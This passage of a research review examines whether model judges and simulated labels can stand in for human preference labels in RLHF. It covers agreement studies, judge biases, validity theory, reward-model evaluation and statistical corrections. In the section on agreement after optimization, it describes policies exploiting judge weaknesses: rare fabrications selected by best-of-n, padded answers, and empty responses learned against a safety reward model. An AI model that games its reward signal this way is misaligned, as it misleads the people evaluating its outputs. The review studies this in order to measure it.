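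Raina and colleagues also had the law students and three model judges rate how thorough each step of the legal analysis was. The models agreed with each other much more than the students did. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.41 for the models and 0.09 for the students. Yet each model's correlation with the students' average rating was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with a pattern they share rather than with human judgment.

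That conclusion is probably right, but noise in the students' judgments accounts for some of the gap. If 0.09 is roughly the correlation between two students, even a judge that perfectly captured what they have in common would correlate with their average at only about 0.48, which makes 0.33 respectable.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports the worst result here. In this field experiment, trained raters and a model graded documents, and the model's average score was 4.2 points higher than the human average on one task and 5.5 points higher on the other.

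| What the raters judged | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, with the right answer supplied | up to 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Refusal or compliance | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Quality of answers about culture | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Thoroughness of legal reasoning | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Documents in the field experiment | −0.40 and −0.21 | 0.21 |

(The rows use different statistics, so only figures in the same row are comparable.)

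Vague instructions cause some of the disagreement. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, used a model to rewrite rating guidelines, such as a five-point scale for story complexity, with more explicit steps and criteria. The new guidelines brought model judges closer to the human ratings and to each other.

Preference labeling for chatbots is usually more like the tasks in the lower rows of the table than those in the upper rows, because raters have no reference answer. High kappas on fact-checking or refusal tasks are therefore weak support for using a simulator to supply preference labels.

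### Agreement with which people?

A model judge can agree moderately with one group of people and hardly at all with another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated separately. A 32-billion-parameter judge's ratings had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality being rated, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers' ratings.

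One crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain why the judge predicted the crowd ratings so poorly. The experts predicted them no better than the judge did. A more capable judge didn't help either. Between the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the largest, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.05.

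The two groups seem to have been rating different things. Differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce. The crowd's ratings depended more on which news article a summary was about than on which system wrote it. An experimenter who used the crowd's ratings to compare the systems would have found almost no difference between them, however many ratings the crowd supplied.

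Narayanan doesn't establish why the groups differed. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, while the crowd workers rated once and independently. The comparison also uses a single dataset, chosen because few others publish separate ratings from two groups. Still, it shows that a claim of agreement with humans is incomplete unless it specifies which humans. Someone who validates a simulator against experts and then hires crowd workers may have validated it against the wrong group.

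What people are told about a model can also shift their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 participants a chatbot and told some of them that it was a stronger or weaker model than it really was. Those who expected a stronger model rated it more favorably, and the gap narrowed but did not close after participants used the chatbot for three tasks. The description had no effect on the quality of the work they produced. Human ratings therefore depend partly on how researchers collect them, although blind comparisons avoid this particular problem.

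### From single verdicts to rankings

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether recent models rank systems correctly even when they often disagree with people on individual items. They had five model judges re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better response. They then ranked the nine systems by the human votes and, separately, by each judge's verdicts.

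The rankings were compared with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so each disagreement lowers tau by about 0.06.

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking | System pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
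| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 of 36 |

All five kappas are low, partly because a single vote is a noisy reference and partly because Han and Kim left out human ties, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. Two judges still reproduced the human ranking almost exactly. A third produced a ranking only slightly better than a random one, though it ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have hurt it. Before the experiment, Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

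The larger Claude models matched voters less well than the small one did. They may have applied higher standards than casual voters, for instance by giving more weight to correctness. The experiment can't show whether this is true because it measures only what voters preferred.

Han and Kim also measured how many verdicts each judge needed to identify the voters' favorite in the 23 system pairs that had a clear one. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes took 50 or more on eight of them. So a well-matched judge can be more efficient than people. But even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus never settled on the voters' choice for eight pairs, and GPT-6 Luna never did for 16. Those judges behave more like the second judge in the 80% example, whose problem is bias rather than a shortage of data.

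Raina's legal study is another case where the rankings matched despite weak agreement on individual items. All three students and all three models agreed on which prompt came first, second and last. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 with a single prompt matched people's labels about as well as a person did, but it ranked PPO below best-of-1024, while people ranked PPO higher.

A second judge from another company is a useful but limited check. When Han and Kim accepted only conclusions that GPT-6 Luna shared with Haiku, seven of eight were right, compared with seven of 14 for Luna alone. But this left 15 of the 23 comparisons without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 and were wrong about the same one, so combining them gained nothing. Without human votes, an experimenter can't tell which of these situations applies.

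### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias has become less severe, though the measurements aren't directly comparable. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers from the same model, then reversed the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. In Han and Kim's experiment, the five newer judges were consistent in 79% to 89% of cases, but the responses came from different systems and were easier to tell apart. Asking for a verdict in both orders and counting a conflict as a tie, as both teams did, removes most of the bias but requires twice as many judgments.

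Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by taking 23 answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of the list to each, which made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had people and model judges rate how verbose 25 models were. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's. Contreras reads this as verbosity bias, but much of the gap may come from noise in the human ratings, which had a reliability of only 0.31. The standard correction, dividing by the square root of the reliability, raises 0.44 to about 0.79. The ratings also measure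 wordiness rather than quality, so they can't show how much length would raise a judge's preference for a response.

Self-preference is difficult to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they had too little data to call this a bias. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier work often confused bias with real differences in quality, and uses expert ratings of the same responses to separate the two. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in the usual experiments and estimates that correcting it could cut measurement error by 89.6%.

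Comparing judges with human voters avoids part of this problem. Arena (2026), the company that runs Chatbot Arena, reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. For example, if people chose a model's responses 40% of the time, the model would choose them 68% of the time. Han and Kim found that a related preference, for systems from the judge's own company, varied widely.

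| Judge | Extra preference for its own company's systems |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +19 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +13 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | −4 points (could be chance) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −14 points |

The figures measure how much more a judge favored its own company's systems than voters did, relative to its treatment of other companies' systems. Haiku favored Claude models less than voters did, while GPT-6 Luna favored Claude models 25 points more than voters did, a larger difference than for Opus or Sonnet. A rule against using judges from the same company would therefore miss some of the largest biases.

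Self-preference may matter less in experiments that compare training methods than in comparisons between companies' products. The competing policies usually start from the same model, so a judge biased toward that model's style will favor all of them. The bias would still affect the result if one method changed the style more than another. Length bias is a greater risk because methods often differ in how much they lengthen responses.

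### Agreement before and after optimization

All of these agreement figures come from fixed sets of responses that nobody had optimized against the judge being tested. Training shifts the responses toward whatever the judge scores highly.

A small validation sample will usually miss a rare error that training can exploit. In the earlier example, fabrications made up one response in 1,000, yet best-of-1,000 chose one for 63% of prompts. A validation sample of 100 pairs contains 200 responses, so it has an 82% chance of including no fabrications. If it includes one, agreement falls by only about one percentage point. A judge could pass the alternative annotator test on ordinary responses and still fail on most of the responses that reach the final evaluation.

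Zheng and colleagues created this problem by hand when they wrote padded lists. The judges nearly always preferred the padded answers, although they correctly rated two identical answers as a tie. Oh and colleagues' policy learned to give empty responses when trained with a safety reward model. This is a more extreme case, because a sample of normal chatbot answers would have contained few or no empty responses.

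Optimizing against a model judge can still produce something people like. In November 2026, Arena reported that reinforcement learning with a judge that tries out applications, instead of only reading their code or looking at them, had raised a model's score by 50 Arena points. A judge that uses an application can notice that a button doesn't work, so a policy has fewer ways to get a high score with a bad product. But a higher score from a judge isn't enough to show that people prefer the result. When critics cited an improvement on Arena-Hard, Arena objected that the test couldn't support a claim about human votes because it used a model judge and no human labels.

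Different training methods also produce different responses, so a single agreement rate can't describe how well a judge matches people on all of them. A judge might agree with people on 80% of comparisons involving the baseline's responses but only 60% involving responses from a method that optimizes harder, with most of the extra errors favoring the second method. The experimenter can't measure either rate until both policies have finished training.

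## What would it take to call a simulated label count a measure of human labels?

Psychologists can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they have spent decades working out what evidence justifies treating a test score as a measure of something else. Their theory of validity also applies to simulated label counts, which researchers want to interpret as the number of labels people would have to give.

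### Criteria and constructs

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that early researchers validated a test by correlating it with an outcome they already trusted, called the criterion. An employer who finds that a block-stacking test predicts job performance needn't care what else the test measures.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses constructs, which are attributes that no single outcome defines. In one example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. That figure is all a researcher needs to predict sweating. To conclude that the test measures anxiety, the researcher must also rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Negligible correlations between test scores and both career goals and social class would help.

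A claim about label savings involves a criterion, the number of human labels, which anyone with enough money can count by running two methods with people. The performance those labels are meant to achieve is a construct, because no single outcome defines a good response. A simulated experiment can therefore mispredict the number of labels or count labels toward the wrong goal.

Cronbach and Meehl allow one measure to simply replace another only if the two correlate so strongly that neither has any appreciable consistent variation that the other lacks. Model judges and people do not agree nearly that closely on chatbot preferences. When a substitute falls short of this standard, the researcher has to investigate what it measures and how well, and the answer is a matter of degree. For example, if a creativity test correlates at 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task and at 0.40 with arithmetic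 knowledge, which is irrelevant, between 36% and 84% of its reliable variation may reflect creativity.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two main threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the score leaves out part of the construct, as a reward model's score would if the model couldn't tell true claims from false ones. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the score depends on something outside the construct, such as response length.

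Construct-irrelevant easiness, a kind of construct-irrelevant variance, could lower simulated label counts. Messick uses the term for readers who do well on a comprehension test because they already know the passage. A proxy reward model that shares a simulator's tendencies from pretraining has a similar advantage. It needs fewer labels for reasons unrelated to how well the training method uses them.

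Messick also insists that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes the same idea from the American professional standards for testing, which define validity in terms of the evidence for interpreting scores in a particular way for a particular use. A simulated label count could therefore be valid for comparing two algorithms inside a simulation but not for setting a labeling budget.

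Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this theory to computing in 2021. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), they showed that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their seven-component framework for construct validity to model judges. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) cites Salaudeen and colleagues' argument that many language-model benchmarks are used to support claims about constructs without an adequate study of validity.

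### Reliability and shared methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on a single scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait with methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts with methods as different as possible. Rerunning a simulated experiment with a new random seed tests reliability. Repeating it with a second reward model trained on the same human data is only a slightly harder test, while repeating it with human raters is a much harder one.

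A measure can be very reliable and still fail to track what it is supposed to measure. Contreras gave 25 language models a 300-item questionnaire about their own behavior, asking each item 30 times. The answers formed five traits with reliabilities of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but the models' self-descriptions correlated on average at only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behavior. On one trait, how responsive a model is to the user, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by model judges and at 0.18 with ratings by people. Someone who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have concluded that it worked fairly well for that trait. With just 25 models, though, the difference between the two correlations barely reached statistical significance.

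To find such problems, Campbell and Fiske measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. The table below shows an example with invented numbers. People rate a set of responses for helpfulness and length, and a reward model with two outputs scores the same responses on both traits. Reliabilities are in parentheses.

| | Helpfulness, people | Length, people | Helpfulness, reward model | Length, reward model |
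|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, people | (0.70) | | | |
| Length, people | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
| Helpfulness, reward model | 0.40 | 0.55 | (0.95) | |
| Length, reward model | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | (0.95) |

The 0.40 correlation between the reward model's helpfulness scores and people's is not enough to show that the reward model measures helpfulness, because the model's scores correlate more strongly with people's ratings of length (0.55). Among responses that people consider equally long, the correlation between the two sets of helpfulness scores falls to about 0.3.

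The reward model's scores for helpfulness and length have a correlation of 0.75, so a researcher who had only those scores would conclude that helpful answers are usually long. In people's ratings, the correlation is only 0.30, or 0.40 after correcting for noise. Most of the apparent link between helpfulness and length comes from using one model to produce both scores. An experiment in which a single simulator labels the data and scores the policies has the same weakness, because the labels and the final score share a method.

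Human ratings have method effects too. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. When classmates rated one another, their ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78. But their ratings of a trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The ratings probably reflected the classmates' general impression of each child.

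### From simulator scores to a labeling budget

*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) proposes a way to choose among the many possible checks on a measure. The researcher writes out every inference from the score to the conclusion, along with its assumptions, and then tests the most doubtful ones. Kane's example is an algebra test that places students in either calculus or a remedial course. Even if the test measures algebra perfectly, placing low scorers in the remedial course doesn't help them unless the course teaches what they lack.

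Suppose a developer concludes from a simulated experiment that method A needs one-tenth as many human labels as method B. That conclusion rests on four inferences.

| Inference | Main assumption | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| From simulator scores to win rates and a label ratio | Both methods have equally good settings, and the win rates are precise | Repeated training runs; a full count of labels, including those for tuning |
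| From one experiment to other prompts and simulators | The ratio doesn't depend on the experimenter's particular choices | Ratios for several target win rates, new kinds of prompt and simulators with different errors |
| From simulators to people | Human labels raise both methods' requirements by the same factor, and human judges agree about which policies perform equally well | Both methods run at several label counts, with people labeling and judging |
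| From the ratio to a decision about data collection | The saving is worth what method A costs in other ways | Prices, delays, computing costs and the consequences of consulting fewer people |

The first inference needs more precision than an ordinary comparison of win rates, because a small error in a win rate becomes a large error in the ratio.

Kane notes that a statement like "John got a 60 on the placement test" leaves out the date, the room and the grader, on the assumption that they don't matter. The claim "A needs ten times fewer labels" similarly leaves out the prompts, the starting policy, the target win rate and the simulator. Leaving them out is safe only if the ratio stays about the same when they change. Trying a second simulator from a different company may not test this well, because leading models share many errors.

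The third inference has the least support, because nobody seems to have tested two competing methods for language models with human labelers at several label counts.

How precise the fourth inference must be depends on the decision. If labels cost the same under both methods, a ratio of r saves 1 − 1/r of the labeling bill, which is 50% for a ratio of 2, 90% for 10, and 99.9% for 1,000. A developer who is only choosing between the methods may therefore be right to choose A even if the true ratio is much less than ten.

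A developer who uses the ratio to decide how many labels to buy has less room for error. Suppose method B needs 200,000 human labels to produce an acceptable policy, and the developer buys 20,000 for method A because the simulated ratio is ten. If the true ratio with people is five, method A needs 40,000 labels, twice as many as the developer bought.

Labels may also cost more under one method than another. A method that updates its models after every small batch needs raters who are available throughout training, while a method with a fixed dataset can collect its labels at any time. Messick would also count the social consequences of deciding to buy fewer labels. Buying a tenth as many could mean consulting far fewer people, making it easier to miss what smaller groups want.

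Each inference in such a chain adds doubt. If each of the four independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be only 41%.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face a problem much like drawing conclusions about people from simulators. A trial that waits to see which patients die can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint that responds sooner, such as blood pressure or tumor size. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed conditions for relying on a surrogate. The most demanding requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's entire effect on the final outcome. This means that once doctors know a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment the patient received shouldn't change their prediction of the outcome.

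A surrogate can track outcomes well in individual patients and still fail this condition. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular beats had responded to treatment. More than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo.

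In a simulated RLHF experiment, the training method corresponds to the treatment, the simulator's score to the surrogate, and human judgment to the outcome. Prentice's condition then requires that if two methods' responses to a prompt have equal simulator scores, people like them equally well on average.

A simulator can look excellent when checked on one method at a time and still rank two methods differently from people. Suppose that within each method's responses, people's reward rises by one point for every point of simulator score, but at the same simulator score, people value method A's responses 0.8 points less than method B's, perhaps because A's are padded. If A's average simulator score is 0.5 points higher than B's, the simulator ranks A first, although people's average reward for A is 0.3 points lower.

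The condition also has to hold for each new treatment. A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another that acts differently. Likewise, a simulator that predicts the effect of one training method may fail when another method changes responses in a new way. Medical statisticians also compare effects across many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

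### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to such a set of trials in RLHF. The researchers ran the same training nine times and changed only the reward model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each reward model, the researchers paired the response it scored highest with another of the 16 and used DPO to train a policy on the pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models, casting 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

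| Reward model | Parameters | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 70 billion | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 8 billion | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7 billion | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 8 billion | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 1173 |
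| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 20 billion | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340 billion | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect, although the team picked popular models that did well on RewardBench. The largest reward model finished last. The policy from the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model scored 31 points higher than the policy from its 20-billion-parameter counterpart, which corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons. Size alone evidently doesn't make a reward model's labels a better guide to what people like.

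Frick and colleagues then looked for measurements that could have predicted these results before training. The best predictor was accuracy, or how often a reward model picked the response people had preferred in a separate set of 16,038 comparisons. A reward model's ability to rank 20 existing chatbots had almost no correlation with the results, and its RewardBench score correlated negatively with them. Accuracy on a reward model's weakest categories of prompt predicted the results better than its average accuracy did. The team suggests that training can exploit a weakness in any category.

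Agreement on single pairs was the best predictor in this experiment, where the reward models supplied training labels and didn't judge the finished policies. They were used to pick the best of 16 responses by one model, and accuracy on individual pairs tests that almost directly. A judge has to compare policies whose styles may differ, so a bias toward one style does more damage, and a judge with high agreement can still favor the wrong method.

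Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their measurements and the human results. With only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measurements, and the best of many usually looks better than it is. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) treats as an open question whether accuracy on a fixed dataset predicts performance after training. One reason it might not, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), is that accuracy counts every error as harmful, although errors affect training in different ways.

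All nine policies learned from the same number of pairs, so the experiment can't show how many labels people would have had to supply. It also used only one starting model and only DPO, for which all responses are collected in advance. Frick and colleagues note that methods with a higher risk of overoptimization may need a reward model with different qualities.

### Does the attribute cause the score?

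*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The paper offers this as a simpler account than validity theory, which it criticizes for concentrating too much on correlations and the meaning of scores.

By that standard, a simulated label count doesn't measure how many human labels a method needs. Once the simulator is fixed, nothing about human raters affects the count, so it would stay the same even if people became twice as inconsistent. At best, the simulated and human counts have a common cause, such as how much the method learns from each label. The simulated count might measure that property and help predict the human count, much as a barometer measures air pressure and helps predict rain.

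A method also probably has no single label efficiency. In the thousandfold projection, the ratio keeps growing with the number of labels. If it also changes with the starting policy and the raters, A's advantage over B is a different quantity in each setting.

A gold reward model's individual scores come closer to meeting the causal standard. Its training data records people's choices, so differences in what people like cause some of the differences in its scores. For responses unlike anything in that data, the connection depends on how the network extrapolates and may not hold.

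The dispute has little effect on how to test a claim about label savings, because both sides would need someone to measure the ratio with people. Cronbach and Meehl would ask for a record of the simulated ratio successfully predicting the human one, and Borsboom and colleagues would ask what makes the two ratios move together. A developer setting a budget only needs the prediction to hold.

### What should the labels measure?

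Even if a simulated count accurately predicted the number of human labels, we would still need to ask what those labels are for. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a 2025 framework in which researchers turn a broad background concept into a precise one before designing a way to measure it. In RLHF, the background concept is something like "a good response", and there are at least three ways to make it precise.

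Simulated labels could be meant to measure the choices raters actually make. The ideal simulator would then reproduce those choices exactly, including mistakes and any preference for long answers. The labels could instead be meant to measure raters' considered preferences, meaning what they would choose with enough time and information. Hasty choices would then be errors, and the evidence would have to come from raters who can check facts and reconsider. A third possible target is actual benefit to the user, such as whether a program works or advice turns out well. Raters' opinions are only indirect evidence of that benefit.

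The choice of standard can determine whether a label count exists at all. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training improved the policies as judged by raters' choices but hardly at all as judged by benefit. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, collecting more of their labels may never produce a policy that gives more right answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of a similar problem in testing AI tools on people, where AI can raise scores through fluent or wordy text without improving the skill under study.

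A simulator might eventually measure considered preferences or benefit better than ordinary raters do. Cronbach and Meehl describe how thermometers came to be trusted over touch. People first trusted a column of mercury because it roughly matched what felt hot or cold. They later trusted it more than touch because different observers got the same reading, and because they could use it to find regularities such as stable melting points. A simulator would need similar support from evidence other than human ratings, such as evidence that it can predict which programs will work.

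But a simulator improved in this way could become worse at predicting label counts for ordinary raters, because it would no longer make their mistakes. AlpacaFarm's results show this tension, since the noisy pool simulated human raters better, but GPT-4's more consistent labels trained a better policy.

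## How can a small human study test or correct a simulated result?

Repeating *Efficient Exploration at Scale* with human raters would cost at least $200,000 at a dollar per label, because the baseline alone needs 200,000 labels. Smaller studies can still test parts of its claim. The table lists four designs for such studies, from cheapest to most expensive, for an experiment that compares two training methods.

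| Design | Human judgments | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the final policies with a second simulator from another model family | None | Gains that only the first simulator sees | Errors that both simulators share |
| Repeat the experiment with several simulators and noise levels | None, but many training runs | A label-efficiency ratio that depends on the simulator | Ways in which people differ from every simulator |
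| Have people judge policies trained on simulated labels | About 3,000 | Simulated gains that people don't see | How many human labels either method needs |
| Train both methods on human labels at two small budgets, with human judges | About 22,000 | The ratio for people at those budgets | Whether the ratio holds at larger budgets |

### What the designs add to one another

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms on 1,000 final prompts, so rescoring with a second simulator would take 4,000 judgments and cost only $40 at a cent each. If the second simulator ranked the algorithms differently, the original result would depend on the choice of simulator. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because leading models from different companies share many errors. For the math and coding prompts, an experimenter could also check the answers with software that doesn't model human preferences.

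Repeating the whole experiment also tests the labels, since each simulator's labels are used to train its own policies. The experimenter should report the full range of ratios, not just the average. If the ratio is 12 with clean labels and 3 when a quarter of them are flipped, the advantage depends on how consistently people label the selected pairs. A small study could measure that consistency by having people label 500 selected pairs and 500 random pairs twice each, for 2,000 labels in total. Each repeat-agreement rate would then have a standard error of about two percentage points.

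Having people judge the final policies catches a different problem. In AlpacaFarm, training on the noisy pool's labels produced a ten-point gain when the simulated judge scored the policies and no gain when people did. But even if people confirm that two policies are equally good, the labels counted in training them are still simulated.

Only the fourth design tests label efficiency for people, because the others don't vary the number of human labels used for training. Suppose the budgets are 2,000 and 8,000 labels. Each method needs only 8,000 labels, since the first 2,000 can also serve as the smaller budget. People then judge the four policies, one for each method at each budget. The experimenter should also run the simulator at both budgets. If one method is four times as label-efficient as the other in simulation but only twice as label-efficient with human labels, the simulation ranked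 the methods correctly but overstated the label saving.

A developer who only wants to check a claim that method X needs one-tenth as many labels as method Y can simply train X on 2,000 human labels and Y on 20,000, then have people compare the two policies directly. If Y's policy clearly wins, X's true advantage at that performance level is less than tenfold.

### How many comparisons people must judge

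Suppose two policies have true win rates of 60% and 55% against the same reference policy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of human comparisons per policy must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)²

This comes to about 1,530 comparisons per policy. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number, and a two-point gap (60% against 58%) takes about 9,500. The final test in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* used 1,000 prompts. With one human vote on each, the chance of detecting a five-point gap would be only 62%.

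Comparing the two policies directly requires fewer comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a policy that beats the reference 60% of the time should beat one that does so 55% of the time in about 55% of direct comparisons. Distinguishing 55% from an even split takes about 780 comparisons in total, compared with 3,060 when each policy is compared separately with the reference. But direct comparisons don't show how much either policy improves with more labels.

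Comparing slopes takes more data, because it involves four win rates. Suppose quadrupling the labels raises X from 60% to 70% and Y from 55% to 60%. Detecting that X gained five points more than Y takes about 2,900 comparisons for each of the four policies. The thousandfold projection depends on this comparison, since the projected saving grows only because the exploring algorithm's fitted curve is steeper.

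### From win rates to a ratio

Even when win rates are measured well, the ratio of label counts estimated from them can be very uncertain. In the same example, Y needs 8,000 labels to reach the 60% win rate that X reaches with 2,000, so the estimated ratio is four.

With 1,530 comparisons per policy, Y's gain from quadrupling its labels has a standard error of 1.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points. If the true gain were only 2.5 points, Y would have to quadruple its labels twice, to 16 times as many, to make up X's five-point lead. X's lead is equally uncertain, so the table combines both errors using Fieller's method, a standard way to find an interval for the ratio of two uncertain quantities. The calculation assumes that Y's win rate rises by the same amount each time its labels quadruple.

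| Comparisons per policy | 95% interval for X's lead | 95% interval for the label ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,530 | 1.5 to 8.5 points | 1.7 to 34 |
| 6,120 | 3.3 to 6.7 points | 2.6 to 7.4 |

The smaller study is large enough to show that X is better, but its results are consistent with either a modest or a huge reduction in labels. Reporting only "four times fewer labels" would hide most of this uncertainty.

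These intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Changing the random seed can shift a win rate by three or four points, and judging the same policy more often doesn't average that out. Repeating the training with new seeds does, and the baseline can reuse its labels each time. Repetition is more expensive for the exploring method, which chooses its own comparisons and will need labels for the new pairs it selects in each run.

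### Correcting a biased final score

People don't have to judge every response to correct a simulator's final score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a small set of trusted measurements. For a win rate, prediction-powered inference (PPI) works as follows:

corrected win rate = simulator's win rate on the large set + average of (human verdict − simulator's verdict) on the small set

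A verdict is 1 if the trained policy's response wins and 0 if it loses. The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second estimates the bias and removes it.

Suppose a simulator judges 10,000 pairs and gives the policy a win rate of 66%. People and the simulator both judge another 500 pairs, with these results:

| | Simulator prefers the policy | Simulator prefers the reference |
|---|---|---|
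| People prefer the policy | 260 | 40 |
| People prefer the reference | 80 | 120 |

On these 500 pairs, the policy's win rate is 60% with human raters and 68% with the simulator. Subtracting this 8-point difference from the overall simulated win rate of 66% gives a corrected win rate of 58%.

That correction removes the bias, but here it is no more precise than ignoring the simulator. *PPI++* (2023) improves on it by giving the simulator a weight λ:

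corrected win rate = human win rate on the small set + λ × (simulator's win rate on the large set − simulator's win rate on the small set)

A weight of 1 gives the original PPI, and a weight of 0 uses only the human verdicts. The best weight here is about 0.49, which gives 60% + 0.49 × (66% − 68%), or 59%.

| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 66% | ±0.9 points |
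| People only | 60% | ±4.3 points |
| PPI | 58% | ±4.3 points |
| PPI++ | 59% | ±3.8 points |

The simulator's margin of error is by far the smallest, but it doesn't account for bias, and high agreement with people doesn't solve this problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations of statistical tests on a judge's uncorrected yes-or-no verdicts. At a kappa of 0.81, the tests found nonexistent differences about 37% of the time, compared with an intended rate of 5%. For ratings on a scale, false findings peaked when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a small, constant bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

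### When the correction fails

PPI requires the human-labeled pairs to be a random sample of the pairs the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about. Labels from an earlier agreement study on the starting policy's responses don't meet this requirement. Suppose the simulator overrates the starting policy's responses by two points and the trained policy's by eight. The old labels would correct the simulated 66% to 64%, when the correct figure is 58%. The experimenter therefore needs human labels on each policy's own final responses.

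The experimenter must also finalize the simulator before collecting the labels for the correction. If they adjust a judge's prompt to match those labels, its errors on them will be smaller than its errors on other data, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments of this kind to p-hacking, the practice of changing an analysis until it gives a significant result.

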